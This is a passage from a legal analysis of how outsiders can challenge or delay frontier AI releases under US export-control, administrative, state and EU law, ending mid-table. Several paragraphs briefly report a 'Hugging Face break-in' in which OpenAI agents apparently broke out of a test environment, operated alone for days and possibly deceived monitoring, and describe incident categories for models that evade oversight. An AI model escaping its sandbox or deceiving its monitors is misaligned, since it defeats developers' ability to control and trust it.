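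Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an analogy with ordinary programs. Commerce's rules on what counts as an export to a foreigner inside the United States cover source code but exclude object code, the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out much of the source code from it. Commerce might argue that access to Fable is an export because a rival can "distill" the model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training a new one on the answers. But if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

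Rozenshtein was more favorable to the government and found its authority "facially plausible", but he too doubted that remote use alone was an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce might well have lost under the ordinary standard. The result is much less certain under the *ultra vires* standard. Reasonable lawyers disagree about whether access to a model is an export, and judges generally rule that an agency acted *ultra vires* only when the violation is obvious.

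### When officials do nothing

Suppose a resident of Oakland believes a model due out next month could help terrorists make a virus. She asks the Commerce Department to send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the department declines.

The presumption against reviewing such refusals comes from *Heckler v. Chaney*. Death row prisoners had made a similar request, asking the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injection because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused. The Supreme Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff and has to choose which violations to pursue, much as a prosecutor does. It also reasoned that an agency isn't coercing anyone when it doesn't act.

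A challenger can overcome this presumption if the statute specifies when the agency must act. The Court also left open possible exceptions for an agency that wrongly believes it has no power to act, or that has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. None of these would help the challenger in Oakland much. The export-control statute allows Commerce to restrict dangerous technology but doesn't require it to stop risky AI releases. Even if it did, she would still face the exemption from judicial review.

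She could try to challenge something officials did, such as lifting the controls on Fable on 30 June. *Heckler* would then be less of an obstacle, because Commerce had acted. But the exemption would apply here too, and an *ultra vires* claim would fail unless she could identify a law that required Commerce to keep the controls in place. She would also have to show standing, which is difficult for a harm that hasn't happened.

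### Legion's lawsuit

The first customer to sue over the Anthropic letter wanted more access to a model. Legion LegalTech, a San José company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the letter aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, saying it was falling behind competitors and could not catch up.

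Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that the government had exceeded the export-control statute, the Administrative Procedure Act and a third law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The exemption would have been a serious obstacle to the second of these claims. The court never had to decide, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. (Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented Legion.)

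Federal courts generally don't rule on disputes that have ended. They make an exception for government actions that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. Legion could have argued that the exception applied, since the controls had lasted only 18 days. Instead it withdrew, which left the legality of the letter undecided and Commerce able to send another.

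Even so, Legion had a dated letter that imposed a legal requirement, and it could name the employees who had lost access and the contract they could no longer use. The woman in Oakland has none of this. Her harm has not happened yet, and the government's contribution to it may be an unrecorded phone call.

A company that the government targets directly is in an even stronger position. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *The Orwell Card* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic won a preliminary injunction from Judge Rita Lin in California, who found that "nothing in the governing statute" supported the government's "Orwellian" position. The litigation was still going on in June.

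### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to find out what the secret framework contains. It had asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce Department, the Treasury Department, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy.

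This law suits an outsider much better than the Administrative Procedure Act does. Anyone can request records. If an agency wrongly refuses, the requester can sue without showing that the records affect her or that the agency has made a final decision about a model. But the law has exceptions for properly classified information and companies' trade secrets, so the hacking tests will almost certainly stay secret even if Protect Democracy wins. The two White House offices could also argue that some records are confidential advice to the president.

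Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued. In a records case, such an injunction usually sets a deadline for officials to hand over documents. The group's page on the case, dated 2 September, lists its own filings but no ruling.

Winning would not delay any model, but it could make a later lawsuit possible. If the framework turned out to require developers to wait for written clearance, a challenger could argue that each clearance is a final agency action, whatever the White House calls it. If the framework offered only voluntary testing, that argument would have little chance of succeeding.

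### Is it a licensing system?

The day after the letter, the news site Transformer concluded in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. It cited an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever somebody finds a vulnerability. These critics see much the same danger as the Center for American Progress, though they don't share its politics.

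The sequence of events is their best evidence. Officials made a request, Anthropic refused, and its models went offline. Two weeks later officials made a request to OpenAI, which agreed and launched broadly only after they cleared it. Anthropic's models came back online after the company promised to coordinate future launches. A developer that saw this would probably doubt that the review is optional.

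One argument against calling this a licensing system is that the executive order rules out using its review as a licence requirement. Another is that a licensing system normally applies to everyone in the same position, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That looks more like a dispute with one company, or a grudge, than a licensing system. De Mooy, a sharp critic of the secrecy, still thinks that no statute lets the government force developers into the review. She does mention the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, as a possible way to do so.

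Officials also couldn't easily build a full licensing system from existing laws. An older memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveyed those laws when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. It concluded, in short, that they couldn't support comprehensive oversight, including licences to create and distribute frontier models. It also explained that export rules generally don't cover software that anyone may download and pass on, which would leave out most open-weight models.

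"De facto licensing" seems to fairly describe how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July 2026, but it describes American law poorly. As long as the framework stays secret, there is little evidence of a continuing system.

The label helps developers more than it helps people who fear a release. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission "advised" a book distributor that certain titles were objectionable. It had no power to punish him, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done about the titles. He stopped selling the books. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court treated the advice as unconstitutional censorship. A developer could use the case against an official who hinted at sending an export-control letter, if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech.

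The woman in Oakland would be arguing for the opposite of what she wants. If she persuaded a judge that the White House was running a licensing system, its lawyers would have to name the statute that authorized it. If they couldn't, the judge would probably order officials to stop requiring approvals, and the developer could release the model without any review.

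## Complaints to regulators under American state law and European law

The woman in Oakland can't challenge a federal approval, because there is none. But California, New York and Illinois have laws written for frontier models, and the European Union has a stronger one. She could complain to officials under several of these laws without a lawyer, but she mostly can't make the officials respond. Only the European law expressly gives anyone the power to take a model off the market.

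### What the three state laws require

Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can publish the report on the day of release. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

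The duty to comply makes a company's promises legally binding, at least until the company changes them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It might be able to loosen a rule, release the model, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. A court would have to decide whether the old rule still applied in the meantime.

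New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given an opponent of a release a rule to enforce. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated a rewrite that removed the ban, and she signed it in March 2026. The final law closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

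Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. Unlike the other two laws, it requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first state requirement for outside safety audits of frontier models. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's publication and framework rules, not whether a particular model is safe. A developer could also release a model in February without anyone auditing the decision until the following winter. The audit is still useful to a challenger because the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, including any material deviations from the rules.

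New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The filing is much like registration under the FRONTIER Act, and nobody assesses the model. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

California legislators have also proposed outside checks. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed that private bodies certify developers' safety practices. Early drafts gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits, which would have made challenges harder. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 originally proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. Such a report might discredit an audit, but it would not delay the model's release.

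### What happens to a resident's report

All three states let any member of the public report a "critical safety incident". Like reports under the FRONTIER Act, these reports do little to help the woman in Oakland, who fears a model due out next month. An incident usually has to have hurt someone already. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

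If she does have an incident to report, officials "may" review it but don't have to, as under the FRONTIER Act. None of the three laws requires them to reply. California's law requires its Office of Emergency Services to set up the reporting system, so a court could probably order the office to do that, but probably couldn't order it to act on her report. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

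City councils can offer complainants little help. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves regulation of the whole subject to the state.

The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow the definition of an incident is. It fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody had died, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The break-in could arguably fall under the deception category if the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring, because the test was meant to measure hacking. OpenAI later asked California to cover serious incidents in which a model gets past another company's security. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter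 rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### Who can enforce the state laws

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, which the Legislature cut from $10 million while considering the bill. A developer just large enough for the law to cover earns $1 million in about 18 hours. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the state amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

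None of the three penalty sections mentions an order to stop a release, but attorneys general can seek one under other laws. New York's Executive Law, for example, lets the attorney general ask a court to halt repeated or persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act does not change such powers. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to verify its testing environment was isolated. They mentioned possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida and California have gone to court under general laws of this kind.

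A private challenger can't sue directly under the New York or Illinois law, because both state that they create no private right of action. SB 53 has no such provision. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalty, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place. The San Francisco plaintiffs rely on one of those laws, the Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use it to sue over alleged breaches of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly.

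Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test the virus safeguards before release, then schedules the release without the test. A nonprofit that had lost money as a result could ask a judge to block the release until the laboratory had finished. The judge wouldn't have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because the developer's framework already requires the test.

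This argument seems better than most of the San Francisco plaintiffs' arguments, though the developer would say the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. Its reach is modest, because the nonprofit has to find a clear promise and a loss of its own, and the developer can end the case by running the test or perhaps by deleting the promise. A developer with a vague framework would also be safer from such suits than one with a precise framework, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to be vague.

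### Employees who report a danger

An employee may know about a missing test months before any outsider does. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

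The protection is strong for those who have it. An employee who sues over her dismissal, for example, has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can get a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and an appeal does not suspend it. This is the only injunction that SB 53 offers a private person, and it does not delay the model's release.

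This protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report a suspected violation. The California Legislature dropped contractors from the bill, although outside contractors do a good deal of safety testing. Neither SB 53's list of recipients nor Illinois's similar one includes journalists, so an employee who warned the public before a release would have to look for protection elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law.

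The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects more people than American state law does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects someone who goes public because she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Uploading dangerous open weights fits that description quite well. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. However, many people who test frontier models work in California or London and may have trouble relying on EU law.

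### The European Commission's power over a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly frontier models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

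These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Acting through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, but it can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

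The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 sets a looser standard for a restriction or recall, which is more drastic but need only be "necessary and appropriate". The EU courts would still require the measure to be proportionate, and the Commission would be unwise to order a recall without an evaluation.

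A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission could in principle restrict a model before anyone in Europe has used it, since the notification may arrive during training, but the Commission would first have to gather evidence and hear the developer. The AI Act mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so it offers little protection against a disaster inside a laboratory. A recall would come too late for open weights that people had already downloaded.

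The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before a formal request. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Act gives outsiders no right to take part in that dialogue.

### Who can ask for an investigation

The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has the most influence. It can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Reason to suspect is a fairly low standard of proof, which suits uncertain risks. But the risk must be concrete, so the panel would need to describe a particular danger, such as a jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a nerve agent, not just a general fear of advanced AI. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. A worried researcher could send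 her findings to the panel's members and hope they act on them.

The AI Act gives "downstream providers", those that build AI systems on someone else's model, an express right to complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the rules. The complaint must state the facts, the provisions concerned and why the provider thinks the developer violated them. The Act sets no deadline for an answer. Most downstream providers have little reason to complain about a catastrophic risk, since they want the model and depend on the developer. A campaign group might qualify as a downstream provider by building a small app on the model and offering it in Europe, because the definition doesn't require a provider to charge money.

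Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think there has been an infringement can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products follow EU rules. Complainants don't have to show that the infringement affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures.

National authorities supervise AI systems, such as a hiring program, but only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the product too. A national authority that gets a complaint about a model can ask the Commission to act if this would help the authority do its own work, but the person who complained can't require the authority to ask.

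EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights. A data protection authority must update them on their complaint within three months, and they can go to court if it doesn't. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a similar right to take authorities to court under the AI Act, but the final text omits it.

### Taking the Commission to court

If an NGO asks the Commission to recall a model and the Commission doesn't reply, the EU treaties allow a suit over the failure to act. The NGO must first formally call on the Commission to act and wait two months, after which it has two more months to sue. If the Commission refuses in writing within the first two months, there is no longer a failure to act, and the NGO has to challenge the refusal instead.

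Either way, the judges will ask whether the NGO could have challenged the measure it wanted. The Commission would address a recall to the developer, so the NGO must show that the recall concerns it "directly and individually". The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). The decision must affect the applicant through some attribute or circumstance that sets the applicant apart from everyone else, much as if the Commission had addressed the decision to them. In *Plaumann*, a German clementine importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower a customs duty, and lost because anyone could import clementines.

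This test is particularly hard to meet for people who fear catastrophes. In *Stichting Greenpeace Council v Commission* (1998), residents of the Canary Islands and environmental groups challenged EU funding for two power stations. The Court dismissed their case because the power stations affected them in the same way as everyone else in the area. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, and that climate change harmed each of them differently, through drought on one farm and heat on another. The Court held that these differences did not make them individually concerned. By this reasoning, a person would find it harder to sue over a model that endangers many people than over one that endangers a few.

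If the Commission orders a recall, the developer has none of these problems. As the order's addressee, it can sue within two months and ask the court to suspend the order. The NGO could also ask for an urgent order, but judges refuse one when the main case looks inadmissible.

A downstream provider has a better argument than the NGO for being allowed to sue. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), Metro, a wholesaler, had complained to the Commission that the electronics maker SABA was excluding it from SABA's distribution system. The Commission largely approved the system. The Court let Metro challenge that decision because competition law gave it a right to complain, and a complainant should be able to defend its interests when the Commission turns it down. The AI Act also gives downstream providers a right to complain, though it says much less about how the Commission must treat them. Even if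 a provider were allowed to sue, it could probably win only a proper examination of its complaint, because judges let the Commission set its own priorities in competition cases.

The NGO could also reach the Court of Justice through a national court. If an Austrian authority rejected the NGO's complaint and Austrian law let the NGO appeal, the judge could refer a question about EU law to the Court. This route can't be used to challenge the Commission's own inaction, because the Court held in *T. Port* (1996) that a national judge can't ask it to rule that an EU institution has failed to act.

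Environmental groups can ask the European Commission to review an act or omission that breaches environmental law, and can then challenge the reply in court. Since 2023, groups of at least 4,000 people from at least five EU countries have been able to do the same if they meet certain conditions. Environmental law is defined to include laws that further the EU's environmental aims, one of which is protecting human health, so it may cover the AI Act, though the Act isn't an obvious example. In *TestBioTech v Commission* (2018), the EU's General Court read this definition broadly enough to cover health risks from genetically modified soybeans. An NGO worried about engineered viruses could try to extend that reasoning to the AI Act, but its prospects would be uncertain.

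The European Ombudsman is easier to reach. Any EU citizen or resident can complain about maladministration, including a failure to answer letters, without showing a personal stake. The Ombudsman can investigate and criticize the Commission but can't order it to do anything.

### A consumer group's injunction

The most promising route in Europe may be a 2020 EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved consumer organizations sue companies in national courts over breaches of listed EU laws that may harm consumers' collective interests. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. An organization can ask for an order, including a provisional one, to stop or prohibit a practice without having to show that any consumer has suffered a loss or that the company was careless.

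So a consumer group could argue in a German or Irish court that a developer was about to release a model without the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. This route would avoid both the *Plaumann* test and the Commission's discretion. The developer would object that only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. That is a serious argument, because the exclusive power is meant to prevent conflicting orders from 27 countries. The group could answer that legislators put the whole AI Act on the list without excluding those rules.

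The group could win only if the developer had breached the AI Act. If the developer had assessed the risk competently and decided to release the model, the group would have to persuade the court that the remaining risk was unlawful.

### Complaints that campaigners have made

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT models. The Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Its complaint drew heavily on the risks OpenAI had described in the GPT-4 system card. The Center also wanted an independent assessment before any future release.

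The Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial harm, so it didn't need to wait for harm to occur. It can also ask a court for an injunction. But the agency doesn't have to do what a complaint asks, and private groups can't enforce its statute themselves. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, mainly about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. It isn't known whether the complaint prompted the investigation. OpenAI continued to release models, including GPT-4 Turbo that November.

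In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organized the letter. Google had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety document. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the March version experimental. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so no regulator had to decide whether they applied to an experimental version.

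California's SB 53 would now make that defence harder. Under the law, making a model available to third parties for use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A version that the general public can use probably counts, whatever the company calls it, so the risk summaries would be due the day it was released.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company was, for the first time, treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI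 replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's internal experts had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the company admitted that it had no definitive test for it. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and assessed whether it applied. SB 53 exempts misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds, but this exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A judge might therefore find a violation even if OpenAI sincerely believed its reading of the rule.

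The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project has no right to a decision under SB 53, so it can't appeal if the office never issues one.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the group raised the matter again. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that models that had reportedly operated alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy. He also thought they had probably reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. He admitted this was debatable, because the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not tell the magazine whether the models were Critical.

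OpenAI chooses what to put in its framework, but California law requires the company to follow it. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026) is therefore no longer quite right to describe the framework as a voluntary commitment. If Johnston is right about the models, and OpenAI kept developing them without those safeguards, the attorney general could sue the company for violating its framework, even though the break-in itself wasn't a reportable incident. That case would be much simpler than one for public nuisance, but the penalty would be much smaller.

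| Route | Who may use it | Must anyone decide or reply? | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in California, New York or Illinois | Anyone, after an incident | No | A possible review by officials |
| Penalty suit under a state frontier law | The state attorney general | A court decides | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Unfair Competition Law suit over a broken framework | California's attorney general, or a private party that has lost money or property | A court decides | Possibly an injunction against the release; untested |
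| Whistleblower report in California or Illinois | Safety staff, and other employees under general laws | Monthly updates for internal reports to large developers | An investigation, and protection from retaliation |
| Request to the Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | No | An investigation, and an injunction if the agency seeks one |
| Complaint to a national authority in the EU | Anyone | The authority must take it into account | Action on an AI system, or a referral to the Commission |
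| Complaint to the EU's AI Office | Businesses that build on the model | The AI Act sets no deadline | An investigation, and possibly restriction or recall |
| Qualified alert | The EU's scientific panel | No | The same |
| Representative action in an EU country | Approved consumer organizations | A court decides | Possibly an order against the release; untested for frontier models |
| Suit against the Commission | The developer, perhaps a business that complained, and very rarely an NGO | A court decides | Annulment of a decision, or a ruling that the Commission failed to act |
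| Complaint to the European Ombudsman | EU citizens and residents | The Ombudsman replies | A recommendation that doesn't bind the Commission |
| Open letter about a voluntary pledge | Anyone | No | Publicity |

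## Who is allowed to sue over a harm that has not happened

Tam Hunt lost his case against OpenAI because he lacked standing, so the judge never had to decide whether ChatGPT was dangerous. Anyone else who sues over a feared catastrophe can lose the same way, even if the developer is breaking a law. A plaintiff's chances depend heavily on the court. A federal judge will consider how likely the harm is and whether it will happen to the plaintiff, while a California judge may let a nonprofit sue because it has already spent staff time on the problem.

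### Injury, causation and redress

A plaintiff in US federal court needs an injury that is concrete, affects her personally, and has either happened or is imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a ruling in her favor must be likely to relieve it. The Supreme Court set out these requirements in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Judges base this test on the Constitution, which limits them to deciding real disputes and leaves general policy to elected officials.

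A danger that everyone shares can still meet the US requirement that an injury be personal. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, borrowed an example from Justice Antonin Scalia. If a disaster burns one person's leg and another's arm, each has an injury of their own, however many other victims there are. The threat of a national pandemic could therefore meet this requirement, whereas an NGO's challenge in the EU's courts would fail if the danger was common to everyone.

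The bigger problem is that a shared danger seldom looks imminent for any one person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and their fear rested on a series of guesses about what officials would do. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead. Nobody can show that an AI catastrophe is certainly impending, so a challenger needs a court to apply the "substantial risk" standard. In 2010, a federal appeals court had already rejected a challenge to a particle collider because it found the opponents' fear speculative.

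*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is more helpful to people who want to stop a release. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists but had never sent most of their files to a lender. The Supreme Court refused damages to the people whose files had not been sent, who had faced only the risk that they would be. But it accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask for an injunction to prevent it.

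Whether a plaintiff can show causation depends on the kind of catastrophe she fears. If terrorists use a model to make a virus, their decision comes between the release and the deaths, and federal judges are skeptical of claims that depend on what third parties will do. In *Public Citizen*, tire makers argued that weak rules for carmakers would cause more crashes, and that the victims would sue the tire makers. The D.C. Circuit found this chain far too weak. A model could escape human control without a terrorist's involvement, so the causal chain is shorter, but experts disagree more about whether it could happen.

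Suing the government adds another step, because officials only allow the release. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on an abortion drug, a plaintiff who challenges the regulation of someone else has to show that third parties will predictably react in ways that injure her, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). She could argue that some criminals will predictably misuse any powerful tool, but she would struggle to show that they will hurt her.

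The order she wants doesn't have to remove the danger entirely to count as redress. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Chicago let a village sue over a radio tower that might worsen flooding, and required only that the order make a flood less likely. By that reasoning, stopping one developer could be enough even if its rivals carry on. The judge in Hunt's case took a stricter view.

### When a risk counts as an injury

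The D.C. Circuit hears many challenges to federal agencies, and it has done more than most courts to work out when an increased risk is itself an injury.

In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the added probability a plaintiff has to show to sue. Beetles had killed many of the pines in part of a Montana forest, and the dead trees could feed a wildfire. The Forest Service compared 14 logging plans and chose one that would reduce the area of high-risk fuel by 5.4%. The plaintiffs, who included a lumber company and two nonprofits, wanted a plan that would reduce it by 14.2%. The trial judge dismissed the difference in fire risk as speculation, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The plaintiffs then lost mostly on the merits.

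This rule resembles the one that Justice Ryan proposed in the Wilsonville waste case, except that it governs who may sue rather than who should win. It is well suited to plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe. But the D.C. Circuit also relied on the agency's own comparison of the fire risks, and on evidence that some of the nonprofits' members hiked and camped in the forest. No agency has published a comparison of the risks of releasing an AI model with the risks of waiting, and plaintiffs cannot show that they are especially exposed to a model because they live or spend time near it.

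Ten years later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the same court decided that a very small risk was enough to sue over. The EPA had allowed farmers to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that exposes people to more ultraviolet light by damaging the ozone layer. The court at first dismissed the case because the risk per year was trivial, but changed its mind after the EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. Each person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's calculation and 1 in 200,000 by the pesticide industry's. The Council, an environmental group, had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get skin cancer because of the rule.

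A lifetime risk of 1 in 129,000, spread over 75 years, is only about 1 in 10 million a year, so the choice of period makes a big difference. Other federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether any measurable increase in risk is enough to sue, and the D.C. Circuit didn't decide the question.

The D.C. Circuit took a much stricter view in the 2007 *Public Citizen* case. The nonprofit, now one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, argued that a federal rule on tire-pressure warning lights was too weak and that some of its 130,000 members would die in avoidable crashes as a result. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. He called for a "very strict understanding" of "substantial", because nearly every regulation leaves somebody at slightly more risk than another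 version would. He also wrote that the number of members did not help the group's case, since 130,000 remote claims were no better than one.

The judges let Public Citizen submit evidence, and it hired a statistician who estimated that the rule added between 0.21 and 1.2 deaths per million members a year, or between 1.2 and 8.3 per 100,000 over a lifetime. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected his figures as unreliable. He had included recalled tires, which often failed because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which Public Citizen's preferred standard would turn the warning light on sooner, but ignored the 39% in which it would do so later.

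So the court never decided whether a reliable estimate of that size would have been enough. Two of the three judges added that they would have agreed with their more skeptical colleague if the court's earlier decisions had allowed it.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million Americans, and that better defences end the danger after ten years. Suppose also that a nonprofit has 130,000 members, spread evenly across a country of 340 million people. These numbers are illustrative.

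The chance of an attack over the ten years is about 1%. An attack would kill about 1 in 340 people, so each member's chance of dying in one is about 1 in 34,000. Among 130,000 members, that is about four expected deaths. The last column of the table gives the results for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

| | The pesticide case | Heron: a million deaths | Heron: everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
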